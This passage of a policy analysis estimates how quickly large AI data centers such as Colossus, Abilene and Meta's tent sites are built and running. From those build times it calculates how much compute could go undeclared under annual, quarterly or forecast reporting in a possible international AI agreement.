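The New Mexico campus has made more progress on its buildings than on its electricity supply. In March 2026 the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have brought natural gas to the campus. On 24 September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause for events outside a company's control. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) links the notice to energy delays. Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD* explains that the notice protects Oracle if the campus does not open in 2028 as planned, and reports Oracle's reply that such notices do not by themselves establish a delay.

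That is true contractually, but Project Jupiter's air permit is late. According to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026), the developers and the state's Environment Department asked on 3 November to cancel the permit hearing planned for 7 December. Oracle had changed the design of the fuel-cell power plant in October, and the department couldn't say how long its review would take. The decision will probably fall to the administration of Governor-elect Deb Haaland, who has said she will pause large data-center development on her first day in office.

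### Meta's tents

Meta puts AI chips in tents, which it calls "rapid deployment structures", so that it doesn't have to wait for a permanent building. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the ones at Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, as long rectangular buildings of waterproof fabric on an aluminium frame.

Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that the first five buildings at New Albany each took between two and three years to build. Meta started five tents of about 125,000 square feet there between April and June 2026, and satellite images show that all five are now standing. The tents may not contain working chips, though, and Cleanview estimates that the strategy has halved the time to build computing capacity, a smaller saving than those dates suggest.

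A Meta tent project was also the fastest of 138 US projects in SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026). SynMax sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, and outsiders can't fully check its data. The report dates the land clearing to 27 April 2025 and the first structures to 22 June, eight weeks later, but gives no date for when the chips started working. Across its 11 projects, Meta was slower than the industry average, so the tents seem to explain the speed better than anything else Meta does.

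Estimates for Prometheus as a whole have changed too much to give a build time. In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that the campus had no capacity on 20 September 2025 and 410,000 H100e on 18 January 2026, which would be faster than any build in Memphis up to that point. It also expected capacity to reach a million H100e by 1 October. But Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated on 2 October, estimates only 536,000. Epoch had already removed one tent from its count in April, after an industry expert said that it wasn't for AI. Prometheus also includes space in other companies' data centers, where Meta can add chips without visible construction.

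Meta's site in Temple, Texas, would have been built even faster if the dates in Epoch's series marked the start and end of construction. The series lists the site at zero on 15 November 2025 and at 170,000 H100e on 9 December, 24 days later. That capacity is larger than the first stage of Colossus 1.

Epoch AI's *Meta Temple* describes a much longer history. Meta cleared the land in April 2022, built part of a conventional data center, and demolished it by April 2023 in favour of a design for AI. On 15 November 2025, the two new buildings looked complete from outside, with all their electrical and cooling equipment in place. The zero therefore means that Epoch had no sign of operation yet. Meta may have been installing chips for weeks by then. The rebuild took up to 32 months.

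The second date is also weak, because it comes from a report that activity connected with an air permit for emergency diesel generators had begun. That doesn't show the chips were running, and the regulatory filing gave 1 March 2026 as the planned completion date. The difference would matter to an inspectorate, because a site that started on 9 December 2025 belongs in a declaration with a reference date of 31 December, while one that started on 1 March 2026 doesn't have to appear until the following year's.

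The pair does show that the last stage of construction gives little warning before a site starts running. From outside, a nearly finished building can look almost the same as a working one, and all 170,000 H100e can start up between two satellite images.

Epoch lists similar pairs of dates for three other Meta sites. Jeffersonville goes from zero to 200,000 H100e between 6 March and 4 June 2026, Rosemount reaches the same size between 21 March and 19 June, and Kuna goes from zero to 170,000 between 15 March and 1 June. The intervals at Jeffersonville and Rosemount are both exactly 90 days, which looks more like a standard allowance for installing equipment than two separate observations.

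### Two Chinese sites

There is less dated evidence from China, and it doesn't show anything built as fast as Memphis. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is the better documented. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first building was operating by 11 June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch based the second date partly on satellite images of the cooling towers, in which moving fan blades leave coloured smears.

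That first building had only 19,000 H100e. A second started by May 2026 and a third by August, which brought the campus to 81,000 H100e on 170 MW. Abilene gets more than twice the computing per megawatt, mainly because Nvidia's newest chips are more power-efficient than Huawei's. Earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the outer shell to nearly full capacity, and Epoch estimates 550 days for a similar building at another Huawei campus.

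Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a somewhat faster project in Hebei province. Groundwork was visible on 1 May 2024, and by 17 September 2025, 504 days later, three buildings had cooling equipment and a connected substation. Epoch inferred from this that they were running. Three more followed by January 2026, although an image from late December showed snow in some of the fans. Warm air from working machines would have melted it.

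Zhangbei's size is less certain than its dates. Epoch originally estimated its capacity in January 2026 at 130,000 H100e, but its July page lists 32,000 for the same month, assuming that Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20 chips. An error that large would matter far more to an agreement on computing capacity than a few weeks' uncertainty about the opening date.

The two campuses built by Chinese companies took about as long as Abilene to reach first operation, or a few months longer. Two examples are too few to show how fast Chinese companies can build.

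### How long does a large site usually take?

Epoch AI found a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power for the first 13 US sites it covered, though some of those dates were forecasts. On its Milam page, Epoch gives a median of two to two and a half years, but it calls the underlying data unproven and says delays are more likely than speedups. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of total power within 16 months of land clearing. Abilene took about 29 months, if Epoch is right about the site's last two buildings.

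A site can run a great deal of computing before it reaches a gigawatt. Abilene, for example, had 127,000 H100e after 16 months. Build times to a gigawatt help forecast the largest sites, but they overstate how long an inspectorate has before a new site matters.

SynMax's 138 projects were all due to come online in 2025 and represent 9 GW, or 82% of the capacity added in the United States that year by its count. The company says the median time from first structure to operation was five months shorter than its older baseline. It doesn't publish the median itself, so it can't be compared with Abilene's 16 months. SynMax also excluded the fastest tent projects and the worst delays from the median. Large campuses often finished as quickly as smaller ones, or sooner, and SynMax attributes this to standardized modules and temporary structures.

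SynMax acknowledges a more serious limitation of the sample, which is that construction speed only matters for projects that start. Nearly 600 US projects, totaling more than 30 GW, were originally due to come online in 2026. By April, SynMax thought only about 200 of them, totaling around 10 GW, were likely to do so. Builders are getting faster, but this estimate implies that about two-thirds of the announced capacity will be late or never built.

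### What holds builders back

Electricity causes most of the documented delays. Cleanview reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven. Stargate's developers decided to build their own power plants instead, and in 2024 Texas approved Crusoe's permit for a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene in six days.

On-site power hasn't always been quicker. Amazon began a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, around the same time as Abilene, and connected it to the grid. According to Cleanview's satellite analysis, New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had only two buildings running.

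Texas has also become less welcoming to data centers. UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*, relaying American press reports, says that Governor Greg Abbott in effect suspended new grid connections for data centers in August 2026 and halted emissions permits in September. The state returned to normal permit reviews on 16 November. Large customers in the grid operator's queue have requested 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and the state's utility regulator doubts that much of the requested demand will materialize in Texas.

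Local opposition can stop a project that has money and chips. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and the Michigan site has also met resistance. But an agreement between countries could not rely much on these limits, because most of them come from domestic law, and a government that wanted a site badly enough could waive its own permit requirements.

SpaceX plans to build much faster than any of this suggests. It has raised its plan for 2027 from 10 GW to about 13 GW, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). The three analysts work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry. They consider the plan possible, count 3.6 GW under construction and say they have identified sites for more than 9 GW. By their figures, SpaceX has arranged over 8 GW of power, which is less than those sites would need.

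Their build times matter more for declarations than the total does. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the construction of MiniHard, a new building beside Colossus 2, at about five months, and expect another in Mississippi to take about four. If SpaceX can put up a new building that quickly, fast construction no longer depends on finding an empty factory. But both figures cover only construction, and the chips may start working later.

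Heffernan's *SpaceX* starts from the company's quarterly report, which gives the combined power draw of its chips as 1.4 GW on 30 June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier. Building 13 GW in the following 18 months would mean adding capacity almost nine times as fast as in the previous year. At the ratio Epoch now gives for Colossus 2, 13 GW of computing hardware would provide about 15 million H100e, and Epoch puts all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Musk's earlier timetables for Memphis also ran months ahead of what Epoch could confirm. The 3.6 GW already under construction, about two and a half times what SpaceX had running in June, is a safer guide than either target.

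## How much compute could appear between two annual declarations?

Suppose a company repeats the first stage of Colossus 1, getting 100,000 H100 chips running in 122 days, and begins just after a reference date. With annual declarations, the site could operate for eleven months before any other government had to be told about it, even if the agreement covered construction sites. In that time, the chips could do more than twice as much arithmetic as the largest AI training run with a public estimate.

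### How long could a site run undeclared?

If states declare only working sites, a site can operate undeclared for at most T + L, where T is the interval between declarations and L is the lag. With an interval of 365 days and a lag of 90 days, that is 455 days.

If they must declare construction too, the build time comes off that total, and a site that takes longer than T + L to build never runs undeclared:

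longest undeclared operating time = max(0, T + L − B)

For a build time of 122 days, the result is 455 − 122 = 333 days.

| Project and starting point | Build time B | Longest undeclared operating time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, from the first rack | 61 days | 394 days |
| Colossus 1, from xAI's start of work | 122 days | 333 days |
| Colossus 2, from land clearing | 192 to 233 days | 222 to 263 days |
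| Abilene's first building, from land clearing | 483 days | 0 days |

Declaring construction would reveal most first buildings on bare land before they started running. Abilene's first building would have appeared in a declaration at least 28 days before it ran, whatever date land clearing began. The Huawei and Alibaba campuses in China took longer to build. Projects that take less than 15 months could still start running before they appeared in a declaration. In practice, these are retrofits, tents and perhaps SpaceX's newest buildings.

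The worst case occurs when construction starts on 1 January. If start dates were spread evenly through the year, a data center built in 122 days would operate undeclared for 152 days on average, compared with 273 if states declare only working sites. But a government that wanted to hide something would choose its start date, and it would lose almost nothing by waiting until 1 January.

### What could 100,000 chips do in eleven months?

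The arithmetic that a cluster can put into training is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time

where utilization is the share of the theoretical speed that the training run achieves. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put Colossus 1 at 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations a second when it had 200,000 chips, which is almost the same speed per chip.

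At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or 3.4 × 10²⁴ a day. Over 333 days they would reach 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

As of mid-2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hypothetical site could complete a run of that size in 146 days and a second before its first declaration was due.

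That comparison makes the site look more impressive than it would be today. Epoch estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, a record training run in late 2026 would need three to five times as much computing as the site could supply in 333 days. Companies rarely publish these figures, so such a run may already have taken place. A government with only 100,000 H100s probably could not have secretly overtaken the leading companies this year, but it could have come within a year of them.

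The site could break a stricter limit on training within hours. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that would stop development of AI much smarter than humans. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a ceiling the site would pass in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which the site could match in 28 hours.

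How much do these results depend on the assumptions? The table changes one at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption changed | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 |
| Utilization of 30% | 8.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 |
| Build time of 192 days | 9.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 |
| Only working sites declared | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 |
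| Half the chips used for the run | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 |
| 30% utilization, 192-day build, half the chips, and true capacity lower by a factor of 1.4 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 |

The site's total depends most on the number format and the share of the chips used. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at major AI companies. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilization in their cost estimates. Those assumptions would raise the site's total to 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The share of the chips is hard to guess because a company normally divides them among training, experiments and paying customers, but a secret project could use all of them for one purpose.

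Under all the pessimistic assumptions combined, the site could do half the computation of the Grok 4 training run, so it might not be able to train a model that matches a leading one. It could still do about 240 times as much computation as the ceiling in MIRI's draft allows.

A data center that takes longer to build can still do more undeclared computing if it is larger. The first cluster at Colossus 2 took at least 70 days longer to build than the first at Colossus 1, but had the computing power of 278,000 H100s. It could have performed 2.1 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in its 222 to 263 undeclared days, about twice as much as the Colossus 1 cluster could have in 333 days.

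### Five large sites in 2026

Data from the real industry provide a second test, because in November 2026 the newest annual declaration would still be the one for 31 December 2025. The December figures below come from a series that Epoch AI published in June 2026, and the November figures come from its database as of the end of November.

| Site | H100e on 31 December 2025 | H100e on 30 November 2026 | Growth factor |
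|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 1,475,000 | 5.3 |
| Abilene | 255,000 | 1,019,000 | 4.0 |
| New Carlisle | 470,000 | 818,000 | 1.7 |
| Prometheus | 92,000 to 410,000 | 770,000 | 1.9 to 8.4 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 769,000 | 2.1 |
| **Total** | **1.5 to 1.8 million** | **4.9 million** | **2.7 to 3.3** |

Fairwater Atlanta is a Microsoft campus that OpenAI also uses. The figure for Prometheus, Meta's campus in Ohio, is a range because Epoch has estimates for mid-October 2025 and mid-January 2026 but none in between, and the campus grew more than fourfold between those dates. The upper figure is probably too high, since Epoch later cut its estimates for that campus.

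In eleven months, the five sites added between 3.1 and 3.4 million H100e. For comparison, Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. The next declaration wouldn't be due until 31 March 2027, so the old figures could become more outdated for another four months.

Errors in Epoch's estimates are unlikely to explain the growth. Even if every December figure were too low by a factor of 1.4 and every November figure too high by the same factor, the total would still have risen by almost 40%.

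The choice of sites is a bigger problem, because these are the five largest sites of November 2026 and they are on the list because they grew. An inspectorate in December 2025 would have picked the five largest sites of that time: Colossus 1, New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta, Colossus 2, and either Abilene or, if it had already reached 410,000 H100e, Prometheus. Colossus 1 has stayed at about 276,000 H100e, so the growth factor for sites chosen in advance is 2.3 to 2.6. This is a fairer estimate of how far a declaration of the largest sites would have fallen behind, but it is still a poor guide to ordinary data centers, many of which didn't grow.

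All five sites in the table had working chips by the end of December, so the declaration would have named them all. Inspectors would have known where the sites were but not how much compute had been added since the declaration. Requiring declarations to include construction sites would not fix this by itself, because Abilene was already on the list when its last six buildings opened. Inspectors would have known to expect those buildings only if the declaration had given the planned capacity of each phase.

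Other sites would have been missing from the declaration altogether. Epoch's series shows no working chips at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin on 28 January 2026 and 450,000 H100e on 16 April. That is nearly as large as New Carlisle was on 31 December, when it was the largest AI data center in the world. If states declared only working sites, Microsoft's campus could run for 349 days after 16 April before the United States had to declare it. On the same assumptions as before, a single training run using the whole site could reach 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, more than ten times the compute of the Grok 4 run.

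The Wisconsin campus is a good argument for declaring data centers while they are still under construction. Epoch was already tracking the campus in September 2025, when it had no working chips, so a December list of construction sites would have included it. The other parties would have received the declaration by the end of March 2026, about when the chips started working.

### The world's stock of chips

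An inspectorate might care more about total computing capacity than about individual sites. If every state declared its capacity, the sum would give the world's stock on the reference date, but growth would make that figure too low by the time the next declarations arrived.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(15/7), or 4.4, in 15 months. Just before a new annual declaration was due, the last declared total would be 15 months old and would cover less than a quarter of the world's capacity.

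More recent figures are lower. Epoch AI reported in late October that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This rate is for new chips, not the whole stock, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a similar figure from November, a 2.6-fold increase in computing capacity in a year. At these rates, the old total would be too low by a factor of 3.2 or 3.3.

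Epoch sees some signs that growth may have slowed further since then, but they aren't statistically significant and might reflect a pause before Nvidia starts selling its next chips, called Rubin. Chip shipments can also jump. According to Epoch, Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed TPU chips doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to about 2 million H100e. That equals an eighth of all the computing that was running in the world at the end of 2025.

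Epoch puts that 2025 total at about 16 million H100e. At recent growth rates, the world would have more than 50 million by 31 March 2027, when the next annual declarations would be due. About 35 million of those would be missing from the newest total on file.

The absolute numbers are uncertain. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The growth factor is more reliable, because an error that affects both years equally cancels out.

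The total also depends on which chips count as declared. Epoch's figure of 16 million excludes about 4 million H100e that Epoch assumes companies had bought but not yet switched on. A declaration of working sites would have excluded them too. Those chips would have been in warehouses, on trucks or in halls without power, and some could have been running within weeks.

These growth rates come from an industry that no agreement limits. A cap on computing would slow growth in any country that obeyed it, so that country's declarations would stay accurate for longer. A country that cheated could still expand at roughly the present rate if it could get the chips.

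### How quickly could someone break the agreement?

The IAEA sets "timeliness goals" for how soon its inspectors should detect that a state has diverted enough nuclear material for a bomb. These goals depend on roughly how long the state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon.

- Fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium is days or weeks away from a weapon, and the goal is one month.
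- A state would first have to extract the plutonium from spent reactor fuel, which takes one to three months. The goal is three months.
- Natural or low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment, which could take up to a year. The goal is one year.

An annual check is therefore reasonable for the material that would take longest to turn into a bomb. A state that stores separated plutonium can file its Additional Protocol update once a year, but inspectors have to return to the store much more often.

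AI chips have no equivalent of the enrichment step. The chips that a company uses for permitted work can start a forbidden training run as soon as someone loads different software. The time to a violation is therefore the time the run takes to cross the agreement's threshold. The table gives these times for 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, and its first three rows use thresholds from MIRI's draft.

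| Line | FLOP | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| New training needs approval and monitoring | 10²² | 4 minutes |
| Ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 42 minutes |
| Ban on new training | 10²⁴ | 7 hours |
| A run the size of Grok 4's | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146 days |

If an agreement banned only runs larger than Grok 4's, reports every few months might arrive in time to stop such a run at a site of this size. But no schedule of declarations could enforce MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP there. To stay under that ceiling while running undeclared for 455 days, a site could have at most 64 H100s, the number in one rack at Colossus 1.

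Scher and colleagues' draft prohibits any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities and gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips inside those facilities, rather than relying on declarations. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the ceiling. To find undeclared chips, the draft calls for supply-chain records, power monitoring and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a country with existing chips could break out quickly and leave others little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen that time to a decade or more, but it would end the permitted uses of AI, so they accept less time to respond in exchange for strong monitoring.

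A late declaration could still help catch a violation after the fact. One chip feature Baker suggests is a tamper-evident log of the chip's activity. With such a log, inspectors who learned of a site in March could check what it had been doing since the previous May. This might deter a government that feared being caught eventually, but it wouldn't do much to deter one that expected the finished model to be worth the penalty.

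Low limits on training also tend to fall over time. Citing historical trends, Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year, or about fourfold over the 15 months between a reference date and the next declaration's deadline. An accurate list of chips could therefore understate what they can do by the end of that period, when 16 H100s could produce roughly what 64 could at the start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies the search for hidden capacity as the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds drop, because existing detection methods work poorly on small facilities.

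An agreement could limit a country's total computing capacity instead of its training runs. Inspectors would then need an accurate count, and how much delay they could tolerate would depend on how much error they could accept. Capacity that grows 2.5-fold a year rises by a tenth in 38 days, so T + L could be no longer than 38 days if the error had to stay below 10%. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows more than twice that long for the paperwork alone.

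Annual figures would be much easier to defend in an agreement that set no limits and only helped governments track the industry. A government could make a fair estimate of this year's total from last year's total and the usual growth rate. It would miss sudden changes and individual sites, but these may not matter if no one has promised to stop anything.

A mutual pause in AI development falls between these cases, and the tolerable delay can shrink while the pause is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that stop improving their AI but keep acquiring chips. The weaker country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of buying chips, it would need only 5.7 months. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worthwhile for both countries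 only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months, which stops being true in the nineteenth month of the pause.

On those numbers, at the start of the pause, a site that ran undeclared for 333 days would use up nearly eleven of the leader's twelve months of warning. By the end of the second year, the secret project could finish five months before the site's first declaration was due.

Gan's dates are illustrations, and most of the inputs are assumptions, including what each country stands to gain. Computing capacity in the model also doubles every six months, which is faster than either of Epoch's estimates. With slower growth, the warning time would shrink more slowly, but it would still shrink as long as both countries kept adding chips. Negotiators who chose a reporting interval that was just short enough at first would therefore have to shorten it later.

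## Would quarterly reports or yearly forecasts close the gap?

A yearly forecast would have included the Abilene campus almost eleven months before its first building ran, but it would almost certainly have missed Colossus 1 and probably Colossus 2 as well. Quarterly reports would work better. If states had to report construction, a site built in 122 days would appear in a quarterly report about a day before it opened, but it could run for up to 333 days before appearing in an annual declaration. Neither approach works well when a company already has a finished building and only needs to install chips.

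### Forecasts in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Convention requires states to declare their chemical plants' planned activities as well as past ones. The Verification Annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site sets the deadline for declaring plans at 60 days before the calendar year begins, which is 2 November. For each chemical above the threshold, the state gives the amount a plant site expects to produce, process or consume, the periods in which it expects to do so, and the purpose. If the site plans more such activity after the state has filed, the state must declare it at least five days before it begins.

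Companies report to their own governments first, which takes time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Frequency and timing of declarations and reports* (2003) required American companies to report an additional activity at least 15 days before it began, so the government had up to ten days to pass the notice on.

It is very hard to prove that a forecast was false on the day a state filed it, and the five-day rule makes up for this weakness. If an unlisted plant turns up in June, the state can say, perhaps truthfully, that the owner made the decision in January. Under the five-day rule, the date of the decision doesn't matter, because any activity missing from the forecast needs its own notice. But an event triggers that notice rather than a calendar date, so the rule provides little evidence of how well a forecast would work alone.

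### What a November forecast would have caught

Suppose states had owed a forecast of AI data centers on the same date each year.

| Project | Forecast due | Situation on that date | Chips running | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | 2 November 2023 | First known talks with Memphis still 129 days away | July to September 2024 | Almost certainly not |
| Colossus 1, doubling | 2 November 2024 | Installation probably about to start | By 17 February 2025 | Probably |
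| Abilene, first building | 2 November 2024 | Under construction | 26 September 2025 | Yes |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 2 November 2024 | Land clearing still 118 days away | Between 8 September and 19 October 2025 | Probably not |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2 November 2025 | Under construction | Between 28 January and 16 April 2026 | Yes |

In November 2023 xAI hadn't yet chosen a factory, so it could at most have said that it wanted a large cluster somewhere. That would still have been useful, because a forecast of how many chips each company expects to install might have warned other governments about 100,000 of them, even without an address. Similarly, in late 2024 xAI may well have intended to expand with Colossus 2, but it didn't buy the building on Tulane Road until March 2025.

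A site missing from one forecast should appear in the next, because running a data center also counts as a planned activity for the coming year. Colossus 1 would have been on the list due on 2 November 2024, 61 days after Musk said that all 100,000 chips were online. Colossus 2 would have run for only two to eight weeks before the next forecast was due. These gaps are short largely because both clusters happened to start in the autumn.

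The worst case for a yearly forecast is a decision to build made the day after the deadline. A forecast describes plans on the day the state files it, so in effect L is zero and the build time starts with that decision. xAI took between 131 and 176 days from choosing the Memphis factory to the announced completion of the first 100,000 chips. With a year between forecasts, a similar site could run undeclared for 189 to 234 days, which is well below 333 but still more than six months.

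It also assumes that companies and governments report their plans honestly and promptly. A government that wanted more time could claim that the decision came later than it did.

### What about projects that slip?

Forecasts also list data centers that don't come online on time. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* examines 168 projects that an industry database listed on 8 September 2025 as due online by the end of June 2026. Of their combined 11 GW, only 5.5 GW came online on time. Another 5.3 GW came online from projects added to the database after September.

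So half the capacity on the list was late, and half of what came online was missing from it. The total was still nearly right because these errors almost cancelled out. SynMax puts the capacity that came online at 10 GW, although the two components it gives add up to 10.8 GW. A forecast like this could be of some use in an agreement that limited a country's total computing capacity, but it would be much less useful to an inspectorate deciding which sites to visit.

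A compulsory forecast should miss fewer projects than the database did. The latecomers were new to its compilers, but some of their owners must already have had plans in September. But SynMax's test extended less than ten months ahead, while a November forecast for the whole of the next year has to extend 14 months. SynMax also sells construction forecasts, so it has an interest in showing that other people's dates are poor.

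A late project does less harm than a missing one, because inspectors can see that it isn't finished. SynMax's satellite images suggested that 12 projects could not open by their reported dates. Eleven missed those dates, and the group's opening dates moved by an average of 282 days. An inspectorate could use the same check to set aside the least credible entries.

A delay may not make a yearly forecast wrong if the building still opens that year. Abilene's third and fourth buildings opened late, but a forecast of what would start up during 2026 would still have been correct. The first building at Shackelford County has been delayed from late 2026 into 2027, so a forecast for 2026 would probably have listed it a year too early.

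States could still list too many sites. If omitting a site breaks the rules but listing one that never opens does not, a state has an incentive to list anything that might be built. Most of the US capacity that developers had scheduled for 2026 looked likely to be late or never be built. Inspectors would have to work out which entries were serious.

### Reporting every quarter

Quarterly reports shorten both the interval between reports (T) and the reporting lag (L). With T at 91 days and L at 30, no information is more than 121 days old, compared with 455 days for an annual declaration with a 90-day lag. The longest undeclared operating time is still T + L − B, or T + L if states report only working sites.

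| What the company does | B | Annual declaration | Quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a site as fast as xAI says it built Colossus 1 | 122 days | 333 days | 0 days |
| Expands a site as fast as xAI says it doubled Colossus 1 | 92 days | 363 days | 29 days |
| Gets 100,000 chips running, counted from the first rack | 61 days | 394 days | 60 days |
| Starts training in a finished hall, counted from the first rack | 19 days | 436 days | 102 days |
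| Builds anything, if states report only working sites | Not counted | 455 days | 121 days |

The zero in the first row has a margin of only one day, so a slightly longer lag would allow some undeclared operation. With the 90-day lag that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, a quarterly report could be 181 days old, and the same site could run undeclared for 59 days. Negotiators who moved to quarterly reports but kept the 90-day lag would lose much of the benefit.

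The margin is also for the complete cluster, but xAI began training before the cluster was finished, 80 to 89 days after work started. In the worst case, the first part of the machine could therefore run for 32 to 41 days before a quarterly report was due. The actual dates are somewhat better. If xAI started work in late April or early May 2024, the site belonged in a report with a reference date of 30 June, due on 30 July. That due date was eight days after training began and 34 days before the announced completion. The local business association had issued its press release on 5 June, eight weeks before the report would have been due.

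Quarterly reports that covered sites under construction would have closed the gap for Colossus 2. Land clearing began in February 2025, so the report due on 30 April would have included the site at least 131 days before its first cluster was complete. Even if the reports covered only working sites, Microsoft's Wisconsin campus could have run for 105 days after 16 April 2026 before it had to be declared, instead of 349.

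Additions to existing sites are harder because they count as construction only if the agreement says so, and the work can be finished quickly. A company that starts installing chips the day after a reference date and finishes in 19 days can run them undeclared for 102 days. In 2024, though, only part of Colossus 1 was running after 19 days, with perhaps 32,000 chips. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 102 days, a little over a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

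A larger expansion could do much more computation before it was reported. In the roughly ten weeks to 15 June 2026, Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 grew by 556,000 H100e. If a company repeated that expansion over the same period, the new chips could run for up to about 51 days before appearing in a quarterly report. On the same assumptions, they could perform about 9.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, nearly twice the Grok 4 figure.

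Quarterly reports would do the most for the world total. If capacity doubles every seven months, a total that is 121 days old is too low by a factor of

2^(4/7) ≈ 1.5

instead of 4.4. At the slower growth that Epoch has measured more recently, the factor is about 1.4 instead of 3.2. On 31 March 2027, the newest quarterly figures would be those for the end of 2026. They would miss only about 10 million H100e, whereas the annual figures would miss about 35 million.

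This would be accurate enough to track the industry but not to enforce a tight cap, since a country could still exceed its limit by a third or more between reports.

### The US proposal of 2024

The United States came close to requiring quarterly reports that included a forecast. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The rule followed from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

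A company would have had to notify the Bureau if it planned either of two things within six months:

- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquiring or developing a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and internal network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

At 16-bit precision, the peak speed of the 100,000 H100s in the first stage of Colossus 1 is about 1% below the second threshold. At 8-bit precision, about 50,500 of them would be enough to reach it. The draft didn't specify a precision, although "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster 8-bit figure. An international agreement would need to specify one, because a site could hold twice as many chips before becoming reportable at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit.

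Notifications were due 15 days after each quarter ended, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The April notification had to cover everything planned up to 15 October. Companies with nothing new to report would have had to say so for seven more quarters, much as states with no changes file null declarations under the Additional Protocol.

If reports were due every three months and covered the next six, a project could begin operating without being reported first only if it went from decision to operation in about three months. If xAI had decided to build Colossus 1 by 15 April 2024, five weeks after the first known talks, it would have had to report the cluster then. If it decided later, the report due on 15 July would still have arrived a week before training began. Quarterly reports with a six-month forecast would therefore have given advance notice of Colossus 1, which a yearly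 forecast would have missed and quarterly reports without a forecast would have disclosed slightly late.

The first notice would have contained little, though. The Bureau planned to reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The Bureau could then ask for corrections within 14 days and clarifications within seven. A company that gave notice on 15 July might not have supplied any details until mid-August. The executive order called for the location and total computing power of every large cluster, but the draft's required question topics were mostly about models, their security and their test results, so the Bureau would have had to add questions about the sites.

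On 26 January 2024, about six weeks before xAI's first known talks with Memphis, the Bureau had already sent a one-off compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing powerful models. A single survey can miss a fast project for the same reason an annual forecast can.

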